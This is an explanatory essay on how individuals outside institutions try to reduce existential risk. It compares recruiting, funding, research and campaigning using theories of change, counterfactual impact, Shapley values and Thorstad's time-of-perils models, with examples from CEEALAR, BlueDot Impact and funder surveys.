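# How individuals outside institutions try to reduce existential risk, and how their strategies compare

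## What is a theory of change for one person outside an institution?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) distinguished four ways this could happen. Humanity could die out early; survive without ever reaching technological maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses and never recovers; reach maturity in an irreparably flawed form; or reach it in good shape and ruin its prospects afterwards. Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that a definition covering only extinction would be too narrow. A totalitarian regime that permanently kept most future people in misery could be about as bad as extinction, and even people who doubt that extinction would be a great loss can agree that such a regime would be very bad.

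Nobody can measure the size of the risk. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an introduction by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reprints the rough guesses that the philosopher Toby Ord published in 2020. He put the total risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 from AI whose aims conflict with human ones, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Another philosopher, William MacAskill, puts the risk of extinction this century at around 1 per cent. As 80,000 Hours concedes, people who choose to study these risks probably lean towards high numbers.

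Governments, companies, universities and established charities employ people to work on existential risk. Others work outside institutions, meaning that no such body directs their work, regardless of who pays for it. They include independent researchers, small donors, organisers of local groups, volunteers and campaigners. A researcher who lives on a grant and picks her own questions is therefore an outsider. One programme can include both insiders and outsiders. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes a three-month residency in Berkeley in the summer of 2026. Two of the 27 participants run a workshop for experienced professionals who are thinking of moving into the field, which is an outsider's project. Others are insiders while they serve as chiefs of staff at new organisations.

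People work outside institutions for several reasons. Some cannot find a job at one. CEEALAR, a residential centre in Blackpool, England, is meant for such people, and its managers complain in *CEEALAR EA Hotel needs a new roof*, a fundraising appeal, that funders favour applicants with a track record. Career changers and researchers with unusual ideas then drop out before anybody has tested them. Others disagree with the institutions. Someone who thinks AI companies create the danger, for example, is unlikely to want to work for one. Some also want more freedom, and a commenter on the appeal valued the centre as a place to work "without constantly performing for funders". Working alone is also faster, since an individual can publish a memo on the day she finishes it, but she is further from the people who make decisions.

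### Three kinds of work

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, a small AI-risk research charity, sorted the options into three kinds of work. Meta-work gathers resources by making money, building a community or improving one's own skills. Strategy work finds out which actions would help. Direct work addresses the problem itself through technical research, political action or developing particular technologies. The four main strategies for an outsider fit these categories only roughly.

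| Strategy | Kind of work | Who has to act next |
|---|---|---|
| Building capacity | Meta-work | The people whom the outsider recruits or trains |
| Funding | Meta-work, or whichever kind the money pays for | The person or group that receives the money |
| Research | Strategy work or direct work, depending on the question | Engineers, officials or other researchers who could use the result |
| Public action | Direct work when it presses for a definite measure, meta-work when it only gathers support | Voters, legislators, company leaders |

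Capacity building and funding together make up enabling work, because both act through what other people do. Muehlhauser knew that the borders were fuzzy. A person might raise awareness in order to raise money, spend the money on strategy work, and learn from it that a particular kind of awareness-raising is the best direct work available. (He also warned that people who do only meta-work for a while tend never to leave it.)

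Strategy work matters a good deal, although it looks like the least urgent of the three. Muehlhauser's list of direct work contained contradictory proposals. Some authors wanted governments to regulate the development of general AI, and others opposed this. Some thought AI would be safer if it came sooner, while Muehlhauser wanted safety research to get ahead first. An outsider who takes the wrong side of such a question increases the risk, and the better she is at recruiting or campaigning, the more she increases it.

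### Ending the chain in someone who controls the risk

A theory of change is an explicit account of how what a person does is meant to lead, step by step, to the result she wants, including the assumptions behind each step. Evaluators of American community programmes developed the idea in the 1990s. One of them, Carol Weiss, suspected that such programmes were hard to evaluate because the people behind them had never spelled out why the programmes should work. Funders in many fields now expect a theory of change. EEF (2026), a British funder of education programmes, lists a log of causal assumptions among the documents that accompany the theory-of-change diagram.

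*Nailing the basics*, a forum guide to the method, advises people to start from the final impact and work backwards, ask how each step might fail, and make clear who acts at each one. The guide's list of common mistakes, which *Theory of change* reprints, includes treating "government introduces and enforces regulation" as a single step. It is at least two steps, because a legislature may pass a law that an agency then neglects. A campaigner who wrote down only one step would consider the job finished once the law passed.

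Who will act is a difficult question for an outsider, because she seldom controls the risk herself. *Who shapes global risk?* (Jehn, 2026) reviews the research on who could cause a global catastrophe and concludes that the danger comes mostly from a few powerful institutions. The United States and Russia hold almost 90 per cent of all nuclear weapons, and the American president can order a strike without anyone else's consent. Very few companies build the most powerful AI models. Six countries hold 80 per cent of fossil fuel reserves. Some fanatics want to end the world, but the studies it reviews found none with the means to do so.

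Jehn's case rests partly on Sandberg and Nelson's model of bioterrorism, in which an attacker has to conceive a method, build and test it, avoid capture and scale it up. Resources help at every step, so the few powerful actors are more likely to complete them all than the many weak ones. Jehn applies the model to people who cause risk, but it seems to hold for people who want to reduce it too. They also need several things to go right in a row, and an outsider has little money or authority to improve the odds.

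One person can matter a great deal when they have direct control over a decision. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain who believed that war had begun ordered a nuclear strike on the American fleet. As 80,000 Hours recounts, he needed the agreement of other senior officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Arkhipov's judgement counted because of his post. Someone on shore with equally good judgement could have helped only by influencing Arkhipov, or the rule that required his consent, beforehand.

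So an outsider's theory of change has to end with a person or body that can alter the risk, and reaching an official may not be enough. Jehn also describes interviews with 16 civil servants, civil-society representatives and people in the private sector. They thought governments mostly react after the event, and short-term politics and national loyalties limit what anyone can do. Several still believed they had influence themselves. One put great value on talking to people who might later advise a government or a sovereign wealth fund, reasoning that a slight change in how they see the world could move tens of billions of dollars. This is an insider's hope rather than a measured effect, but an outsider could also try this approach.

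Jehn's argument is strongest for hazards, such as weapons and AI models. Risk also depends on vulnerability, for example on whether societies have prepared their infrastructure for a huge volcanic eruption, and many more people make decisions about preparedness. An outsider working on it therefore has more endpoints to choose from, but she still has to name one.

### A published chain

CEEALAR, the Blackpool centre, has published its own theory of change. The letters stand for Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research, where EA means effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its residents are mostly outsiders in the sense above; the centre itself is an organisation, and a good case of what enabling work looks like when somebody writes the reasoning down. The starting point, as CEEALAR puts it, is that people who could work on global catastrophic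 risks lack the resources and opportunities to do so. *CEEALAR's Theory of Change*, a post from December 2023, then runs as follows:

1. The centre gives promising people cheap lodging and a supportive environment.
2. They get more done, and they meet collaborators.
3. Their careers change course towards reducing catastrophic risks.
4. Their later work helps to prevent a catastrophe.

Each arrow depends on an assumption. The first assumes that the centre can spot ability that other funders miss, which it tries to do through short first stays and by watching residents work day by day. The second and third depend on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the centre's help and what would have happened without it, so the centre looks for applicants who could not otherwise afford the attempt. The centre also assumes that time limits and a preference for self-directed people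 will turn learning into action. The last arrow has the weakest support. It assumes that the residents' work is the right work and that somebody with power uses it, but the post says only that independent projects are often "cutting-edge".

The evidence is also weaker for the later links. In 2023 the centre estimated that supporting one person cost $750 a month, so $45,000 would support ten people for six months. In its later appeal, it reported 66 residents so far in 2025 and said they were 106 per cent more productive than they would have been elsewhere. These are the centre's own figures, given in a request for money, and they concern the early links. The evidence for the third link consists of individual careers, such as that of a graduate who was bound for an ordinary corporate job but became a researcher at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The centre had not yet followed up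 former residents at 6, 12 and 24 months or tested the theory of change itself, but planned to do both in 2026.

The managers' best example of their influence is ML4Good, which runs training camps. The organisers of its British project met at the centre, and one of them went on to co-found ML4Good as an organisation, with a grant to run 18 camps. This may well be valuable, but it adds to the chain of steps, because one training programme has led to another and the people at the camps must still do something that reaches a government or a laboratory. *ERA's Theory of Change*, from a Cambridge research fellowship with a similar purpose, lists failure conditions next to its assumptions, which makes such gaps easier to see.

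### A worked example

Suppose that an independent researcher writes a policy memo about some existential risk. All the numbers that follow are inventions. The memo has a 0.5 chance of being good, meaning that its advice really would lower the risk. A good memo has a 0.1 chance of reaching a decision-maker, and once there it has a 0.05 chance of changing the decision. A changed decision cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points, which is 0.0001. The expected cut is therefore

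0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.00000025,

or 2.5 in ten million.

Because the links multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result. Raising the chance of reaching a decision-maker from 0.1 to 0.2 gives 5 in ten million, and so does making the memo certain to be good. But the links differ in how far they can rise. Quality starts at 0.5 and can only double, while reach could in principle grow tenfold and the chance of changing the decision twentyfold. A writer who spends another month improving the text can at most double the result through quality itself, though a better memo may also be more likely to reach a decision-maker.

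Whether a reduction in risk of 2.5 in ten million justifies the effort depends on which lives one counts. If the risk is extinction and ten billion people are alive, the reduction saves 2,500 lives in expectation. Bostrom also counts future generations, at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives on his most conservative figure, so he values a reduction of one millionth of a percentage point at a hundred million lives or more. The memo's reduction is 25 times larger. With stakes this large, almost any chain looks worthwhile, so the product is a poor guide to whether a project is worth doing. It is more useful for comparing chains and for finding the link that most needs work.

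Even then the estimate is crude, because if each of the four numbers could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 81. The estimate also leaves out any harm a bad memo might do.

In the invented figures, the weakest step is uptake, when someone with power acts on what the outsider has made. Studies of ordinary policymaking suggest that this is usually the case. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) sent 6,509 American state legislators emails from a university researcher about childhood adversity. Between 14.8 and 22.8 per cent of the first emails were viewed, depending on the version. Emails with figures on what the problem cost the legislator's own state were viewed more often, but the difference disappeared when the analysis accounted for randomisation by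 state. Including these figures did not increase the number of people who clicked through to the policy brief or asked for a consultation. An outsider without a university address might do worse.

Institutions that want evidence do not always use it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of changes to their own letters and messages. The cities adopted the tested change in 27 per cent of cases, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which changes they adopted. Adoption depended most on whether the trial had altered a communication that the city already sent. According to the working-paper version, experts and practitioners had expected the evidence to matter more. If cities often fail to act on their own trials, they are unlikely to act on a stranger's memo, and a stronger argument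 may not help much.

However, *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, a trial report, cites an earlier experiment in which legislators who received a non-partisan technical briefing on a bill were 60 per cent more likely to support it. The bill already existed, so the briefing addressed a decision the legislators had to make. One legislator's support also does not guarantee that the law will change. Still, the result suggests that uptake can be much higher when the material answers a question that someone in office already faces.

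In *Increasing the reach of science using tailored and targeted messages*, Scott (2022) advises researchers to write first to legislators whose committees handle the issue, and to treat the email as "a foot in the door" for a relationship. For the memo writer, this means finding out who will make the decision before drafting the memo, and spending some of the month getting to know that person's staff.

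## How is one person's contribution counted?

If the policy memo does change a decision, it will be partly because someone taught the writer the subject, someone paid her rent while she wrote, and an aide in the legislator's office opened the email. Each of these people could truthfully say that the decision would not have changed without them. Comparing research with funding or recruiting therefore requires a rule for counting one person's part in a joint result.

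The usual measure is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the contribution and what happens without it. If 12 of the people a volunteer phones come to a meeting and 5 of them would have come anyway, she has added 7.

Counterfactual impact concerns marginal value, which is what one more contribution adds. This can differ a good deal from the average. Suppose ten fellows on a research programme produce work worth 100 in total, an average of 10 each. An eleventh fellow gets less of the mentors' time and adds only 4. A donor who reads the average in an annual report and funds the eleventh place may expect work worth 10 but gets work worth 4.

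Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the standard example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had refused the job, another surgeon would probably have taken it, so her counterfactual impact is fewer than 100 lives. 80,000 Hours emphasized this argument in its early years but gave it less weight by 2015, because a skilled post often stays empty when a candidate turns it down. Outsiders mostly create their own posts, which no one else is waiting to fill. But someone else might have had the same idea a year later, in which case the outsider's contribution is that the work started a year earlier.

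Money is replaceable too. In *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a charity spends $1 million on bed nets, but DFID, then the British government's aid department, would have spent $500,000 on them if the charity hadn't. An estimate of the charity's impact must account for this change in DFID's spending. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, adds the assumption that DFID spent its money on something half as valuable as nets. The charity's million then did as much good as $750,000 of nets: the full million, less the $500,000 that DFID would have supplied, plus $250,000 for what DFID did instead.

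### Counting one result several times

Suppose a result worth 90 units takes three people: a recruiter who brings a researcher into the field, a funder who pays her, and the researcher herself. If any of them drops out, there is no result. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of 90, and the three figures add up to 270.

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* explains that the apparent paradox comes from mistakenly adding the individual figures. Each figure compares the actual world with one in which a single person is missing. To measure what the three achieved together, we have to remove all three at once, which gives a loss of 90.

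When several organisations influence the same person, each may count that person's whole contribution as its own. *Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey, 2018) gives a hypothetical example in which four groups each spend $500 to attract the same donor, who then gives $1,000. Each group reports raising two dollars for every dollar spent, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. Joey compares this to the World Health Organization's estimates in the 1990s, which attributed more deaths to the four biggest killers in one poor country than there were deaths in that country.

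A commenter on Joey's post framed the problem as a donor's decision. Suppose one charity spends $6 on research, another spends $6 on publicising it, and together they raise $10 that neither could have raised alone. If the research will go ahead regardless, a $6 donation for publicity raises $10 and is well spent. But if the research will go ahead only with the publicity, the same donation leads to $12 of spending to raise $10.

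It is unclear how common such cases are. In another comment, someone at 80,000 Hours called them fairly uncommon, since people who miss one source of help often find another or do something else useful. The commenter added that 80,000 Hours rarely claimed more than 30 per cent of the impact of a career change, and most often assumed that it had brought the change forward by six months to four years. This is the organisation's own account of its restraint, but counting how much sooner a change happened is a sensible method for any recruiter.

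Enabling work suffers most from double counting because its results always pass through other people. Someone who credits a recruiter with the whole 90 and a researcher with a third of it will conclude that recruiting is three times as good, when the only difference is in the method of counting. (The multiplier argument for recruiting, that one recruiter can bring in several researchers, needs the same care.)

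The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the result among the participants so that their shares add up to the total. Each person's share is the average of what they add when they join, taken over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. Three people can join in six orders. When all three are necessary, only the last to join adds anything, and each person is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 90 × 2/6 = 30.

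Now add replaceability. There is one funder and there are two interchangeable researchers, A and B, only one of whom is necessary. Without the funder there is no result, so the funder's counterfactual impact is 90. Without A, B does the work, and the other way round, so each researcher's is 0. The six orders look like this:

| Order of joining | Who adds the 90 |
|---|---|
| Funder, A, B | A |
| Funder, B, A | B |
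| A, funder, B | Funder |
| B, funder, A | Funder |
| A, B, funder | Funder |
| B, A, funder | Funder |

The funder adds the 90 in four of the six possible orders, so it is credited with 60. Each researcher adds it in one order and is credited with 15. Sempere finds the same pattern in hiring. An organisation with one job and two qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle is credited with two thirds of the value. With three such applicants, it is credited with three quarters.

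The funder gets 60 because there is only one funder, not because funding is inherently more valuable than research. With two interchangeable funders and one researcher, the researcher would get 60. With two of each, nobody would have any counterfactual impact, even though the outcome is still worth 90. The Shapley value would then be 22.5 for each of the four.

### Dividing credit and making a choice

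Sempere thinks people should try to maximise their Shapley value rather than their counterfactual impact. One of his reasons is that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets a few reasonable conditions: the shares add up to the total, equivalent people get equal shares, a person who never adds anything gets nothing, and it makes no difference who came first.

He also argues that chasing counterfactual impact can leave everyone worse off. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and is worth 15, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and are worth 10 each. If both fund P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because P needs both contributions. If Alice funds Q and Bob funds R, each has an impact of only 10. If they maximize counterfactual impact, they therefore choose P and produce a total value of 15 instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each with P and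 10 each with the separate projects, so maximizing Shapley value would lead them to fund Q and R.

A defender of counterfactuals can answer that Alice has left out the option of talking to Bob. If talking moves them both from P to Q and R, the conversation has a counterfactual impact of 5. This seems right in theory, but a commenter on *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* doubted that organisations calculate their impact so carefully in practice.

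The philosopher Toby Ord raised a harder problem, which *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) quotes and tries to answer. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards P. Alice can now produce 15 by completing P or 10 by paying for Q. If she looks only at her 7.5 share of P, she will choose Q, which does less good. Ord proposes treating decisions that others have already made as background and using Shapley values only among people who are still deciding. Alice is then the only participant, and a single participant's Shapley value equals their counterfactual impact.

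Sempere objected that this invites manipulation. If Alice always treats Bob's commitments as fixed, Bob can commit early to a charity he likes and force her to follow. This is a serious worry for large donors who watch each other's plans year after year. It matters much less to someone deciding whether to write one memo, because hardly anyone is planning around them.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) treats the question as settled by Parfit's attack, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), on the idea that each person's good is an equal share of the total. In one of Parfit's cases, a hundred people will die unless four rescuers all join in, and one of the four could instead save fifty people elsewhere. An equal share of the rescue is 25 lives, so on that view she should leave, even though fifty more people would die than if she joined. This refutes equal shares but not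 Shapley values. If the calculation includes her outside option, she adds 100 lives when she comes last, which happens in a quarter of the possible joining orders, and 50 otherwise. Her Shapley value is 62.5 if she joins and 50 if she leaves, so she should join.

Parfit's own rule is to choose the act that results in the greatest benefit to people, no matter how many others also helped to cause it. He also applies this rule to replaceability. If I can save either J's life or K's arm, and someone else will certainly save J but nobody else can save K's arm, I should save the arm.

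This rule is hard to apply to campaigns. A commenter on Joey's post imagined 100 organisations working for a policy change when any 50 would have been enough. No single organisation made a difference, yet the change would not have happened if none of them had taken part. In 1984 Parfit thought such cases needed an extra principle, under which a person may have reason to act because she belongs to a group that together does good. He retracted this in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), where he said that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together.

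A campaigner rarely knows whether the other 99 will be enough, so she can use the probability that her help will decide the outcome. A vote with one chance in ten million of deciding an election worth $10 billion has an expected value of $1,000. If the voter's side turns out to have won by a wide margin, her vote made no difference, but it was still reasonable to cast it.

A reader's comment under the 2026 essay proposes what looks like the best solution, which is to treat assigning credit and choosing an action as different tasks. Someone deciding what to do should ask what will change if she does it, including how other people will respond. Shapley values are better suited to dividing credit afterwards, and to showing a group that its members' claims add up to more than the group achieved.

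Sempere himself points out that these shares have faults even as a way of assigning credit. They depend on who counts as one participant. If the recruiter and the funder in the first example merge into a single charity, their combined share falls from 60 to 45, so they have a reason to stay separate. The shares also don't depend on effort. If Peter hears of a good project and phones Anna, who puts in all the money and does all the work, his share is as large as if he had done half of it. Some recruiting involves little more than a phone call like Peter's. By 2020 Sempere had become somewhat less enthusiastic about his original proposal.

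### How much is survival worth?

These calculations all assumed that the result was worth 90. For existential risk, the result is humanity's survival, and estimates of its value are enormous. By Bostrom's estimate of the number of future lives, the hypothetical memo's reduction in risk of 2.5 in ten million would be worth 2.5 billion lives.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, disputes figures of this kind without disputing that future people count. He uses a simple model, which he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human life has the same value, v. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

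v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20 per cent per century, this comes to only 4v. With a risk of 0.1 per cent, it is 999v.

Now suppose that somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries alone. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of getting through the century rises by fr. Getting through it secures this century's v and the expected value of everything afterwards, which together make v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The gain is therefore

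fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out, so halving the risk from 20 to 10 per cent is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent. A higher risk leaves more to remove but also makes the future shorter. Since f cannot exceed 1, even someone who eliminated all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value. In this model, a very high risk is therefore not a reason to think reducing it is enormously valuable, although people who believe the risk is very high usually treat it as one.

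The memo removed a fixed amount of risk rather than a fraction of it, so its value is the size of that cut times v/r. At Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century, v/r is six centuries, which makes the memo worth 1.5 millionths of a century. If a century holds ten billion lives, that is 15,000 lives. This would be a lot for a month's writing, but it is less than a hundred-thousandth of 2.5 billion.

Thorstad then tries more generous assumptions. If each century's value is proportional to its number, removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk gains 0.5v. If the value grows with the square of the number, the gain is still only 4.5v. Removing a tenth of the risk in every future century gains just five ninths of v.

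### If the danger passes

The most promising reply is that the risk will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation which acquires dangerous technology enters a "time of perils", and is fairly safe if it survives. Suppose that the danger lasts for N centuries, counting this one, and that the risk then falls to a low level, s, and stays there. Someone who lowers the risk now also improves humanity's chance of reaching the safe period, which is worth v(1 − s)/s. That adds

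fr × (1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> × v(1 − s)/s

to the gain. The first term is the extra chance of surviving this century, and the second is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones. The other part of the gain, from the dangerous centuries themselves, is never more than fv.

In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad works out what it is worth to remove a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20 per cent:

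| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1 per cent | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01 per cent | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

In the constant-risk model, the same action is worth 0.1v. The reply can therefore raise the action's value more than a thousandfold, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is nearly zero. Similarly, a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of one weekend should put a lot of effort into surviving it. If she faces the same risk every day for the coming year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she has more reason to enjoy her remaining time than to spend it trying to survive.

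Thorstad doubts that the danger will be brief. If it comes from powerful technology, later technology will presumably be even more powerful, so something has to bring the risk down. Sagan and Ord hope for greater wisdom, but Thorstad finds little detail on how it would arise or how much it would help. Ord hopes, for example, that humanity will become more united. If all countries merged into a single actor, the population it cared for would be twenty times that of a country with 5 per cent of the world's people, but less than seven times that of China or India, which each have over 15 per cent. That would help, but the argument depends on a much larger change.

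Thorstad is more impressed by an economic argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner. As societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. Thorstad replies that most of the feared risks come from technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a device for deflecting asteroids could also send one towards Earth. The argument also depends on societies spending their resources optimally, but each country would rather let the others pay for protecting everyone.

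These objections show that nobody has yet given a good reason to expect the danger to pass quickly, but they don't rule out that it will. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. AI is the largest single source of risk in Ord's estimates, so setting it aside leaves out a large part of the dispute.

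Uncertainty also favours the higher values. Someone who gives the most favourable case in the table a 5 per cent chance, and ignores the others, still arrives at 8v, which is eighty times the constant-risk figure. Arithmetic cannot settle the further disagreement over whether an unlikely scenario should determine a decision merely because its payoff is so large.

### What changes the order of the strategies

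Someone choosing between recruiting, funding, research and campaigning can mostly ignore this dispute over the value of survival. If two strategies lower the same risk in the same century, that value scales the benefit of both equally. The dispute matters a great deal to someone choosing between working on existential risk and, say, poverty. It can also matter when one strategy protects this century and another protects later ones.

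What other people would have done is different for each strategy, and it can reverse their order. Here are some invented figures for one person's options, in billionths of a percentage point of risk removed:

| Strategy | Total cut in risk | Cut that would have happened anyway | Counterfactual cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Funding | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Recruiting | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

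Research ranks first by total contribution but last by counterfactual contribution, because in this invented case an almost equally good researcher was waiting for the same grant. If there had been plenty of willing donors and no other researcher, research would have ranked first by counterfactual contribution too. Multiplying every figure by a thousand, to allow for a long and safe future, would not change the ranking.

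The question of credit arises again when several people are choosing at once. In the earlier example, a recruiter, a funder and a researcher together produce a result worth 90. Suppose the recruiter could instead do research of her own worth 40. If the other two can do nothing useful without her, she should stay, because leaving would replace 90 with 40. But if each of them also has a project worth 40, the three would achieve 120 by working separately. She will miss this if she assumes the others would sit idle without her and so counts her counterfactual impact as 90. Her Shapley share of 30 is a hint that they might do better apart, since it is less than the 40 she could achieve alone. The surest way for her to find out is to ask the other two what they would do if she left.

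## Does recruiting and training others achieve more than doing the work oneself?

The recruiter in the last example gave up her own research so that somebody else could do more. The usual defence of this choice is the multiplier argument. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) compares two ways of using a little spare time. A person could do some direct work, or she could persuade an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of his career. Persuading the friend would nearly double what she achieves in her lifetime.

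The grantmaker says the argument depends on how good her own direct work would have been and how easily she can persuade people as able as herself. Nearly all the evidence in the post concerns persuasion. She offers intuitions about the value of the work she gives up, and admits she has no rigorous method of comparison. She nonetheless has a strong intuition that many of the people who only just get hired at organisations such as Apollo Research or the UK's AI Security Institute would do more good by founding a capacity-building organisation or joining one early. Her team gave away over $150 million in 2025, so it knows this kind of work well but also has an interest in believing that the work succeeds.

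The argument is easier to test as a product. Suppose an organiser spends a year running a training programme instead of doing a year of direct work. The programme yields

participants × share who take up the work × share of those who would not have come otherwise × their productivity relative to hers × years they stay.

Here are two versions with invented numbers:

| | Hopeful case | Gloomy case |
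|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 30 |
| Take up the work | 20 per cent, so 6 | 20 per cent, so 6 |
| Would not have come otherwise | a third of them, so 2 | 5 per cent of them, so 0.3 |
| Productivity relative to the organiser | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Years each one stays | 5 | 5 |
| Person-years gained | 5 | 0.45 |

The organiser gave up one person-year. She gets five back in the hopeful case and less than half of one in the gloomy case, but an annual report would show 30 participants and 6 placements in both. The cases differ only in the share of recruits who would not have come otherwise and in how productive recruits are relative to her, both of which are hard to observe. With the other figures fixed, she breaks even when the product of these two numbers is 1/30. For instance, if her recruits are half as productive as she is, one in 15 of them must be someone who would not have come otherwise.

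The calculation leaves out established researchers' time and the work recruits give up. If each participant takes up 20 hours of an established researcher's time, the programme uses 600 hours, about a third of a working year, on top of the organiser's own time. One commenter on the post had met dozens of people who felt pressure to move into AI whatever their experience, and asked why someone with a decade in public health or in feeding the homeless should do so. Another replied that two doctors with a public-health background now do exceptional work on AI risk. Both may be right, but the calculation should subtract whatever good the recruits were doing before.

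### The growth of AI safety

In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI, and by 2025 more than a thousand did. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide to careers in capacity building, attributes much of this growth to deliberate recruiting and training, but acknowledges that the arrival of powerful language models also brought a surge of interest. The growth alone doesn't show how much recruiting and training achieved, because it would have looked much the same if most of the recruits would have joined the field anyway.

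80,000 Hours' main example is BlueDot Impact, which has run courses on AI safety since 2021 and has a staff of seven. More than 7,000 people have taken part, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, assuming the courses made each of those people about 10 per cent more likely to enter the field. At 1 per cent, the figure would be ten careers, still more than one per staff member, though this ignores what the courses cost and who else helped to run them.

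These totals are hard to reconcile. If the field had only just passed a thousand people, almost everyone in it would have to be a former BlueDot student. The field is probably a good deal larger by now, or the two counts define it differently. Many people also probably took the course because they had already decided to look for a job in AI safety, and a programme should not count them as its recruits.

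Training has since expanded a great deal. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run such programmes, estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, compared with about 300 in fellowships for other kinds of work. New researchers will therefore often compete for the same posts, and training one more may only change who gets the job. However, 80,000 Hours says that employers still struggle to hire. Some posts attract hundreds of applicants, but few have the necessary skills, and those few tend to get several offers. If so, adding another applicant achieves little unless that person is outstanding.

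The shortage of people to run the programmes seems to be worse. IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. This supports the Coefficient Giving grantmaker's view of where able people are scarce, at least for those who would be good at organising.

### Asking people what influenced them

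Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, surveyed people in 2020 and 2023 about how they came to work on catastrophic risks. For the 2020 survey, it asked advisers in each field to suggest people whose careers seemed likely to do a great deal of good. It sent 242 invitations and received 217 replies, even though the questionnaire took around three hours. Each respondent could claim $200 or send it to a charity. Some of the advisers worked at organisations that the questionnaire asked about.

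Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that organisations received 60 to 70 per cent of the credit for increasing the respondents' expected impact. Books and other writing received 20 to 30 per cent, and local groups and discussion forums 10 to 20 per cent. Another question let respondents credit conversations with particular people, and these received about 30 per cent. On that measure a few individuals had as much influence as whole organisations, which is encouraging for someone working without one. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40 to 55 per cent of the credit given to local groups. Those groups may be unusually effective, or the funder's advisers may mostly have known people from such places.

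The 2023 sample was larger, with 329 people, including staff of AI companies, people at research, policy and capacity-building organisations, and some who were just starting out. Respondents named, without prompting, the four things that had most influenced their current career path. They could give any answer, including "my partner". *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60 per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came first with 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20 per cent, the effective altruism movement's conferences with 12 per cent, and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early author on AI risk, with 11 per cent.

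The grantmaker admits several weaknesses. The team found its respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity building themselves. Respondents who knew the grantmaker was asking may have thought first of projects it funds. The answers mostly concern events between 2020 and 2022, before AI safety had as large a public audience as it has now.

The choice of sample can greatly affect how influential an organisation appears. In 80,000 Hours' own 2022 user survey, 61 per cent of respondents considered it the most influential effective altruism resource for their careers. In the funder's survey a year later, only 20 per cent put it among their top four influences. The questions differed, but much of the gap probably arises because people who answer an organisation's user survey already use it.

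Both surveys also looked mainly at people who had stayed, a problem that a better sample would not solve. Rose calls the 2020 data "primarily data about success stories". People who lost interest after a few meetings, or whom a clumsy organiser put off for good, would rarely have received the questionnaire. The surveys therefore cannot show what share of participants take up the work. They also cannot show how many would have done so anyway, because respondents can only guess what they would have done without the group or the conference.

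Individual stories at least make clear that people mean different things by influence. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, recalls that older students at Harvard made sure he applied for things, and he thinks this made him much more likely to attend the bootcamp that started his career. Catherine Brewer, now at Coefficient Giving, guesses that friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner. (The grantmaker collected both accounts and says that they are to some extent cherry-picked.)

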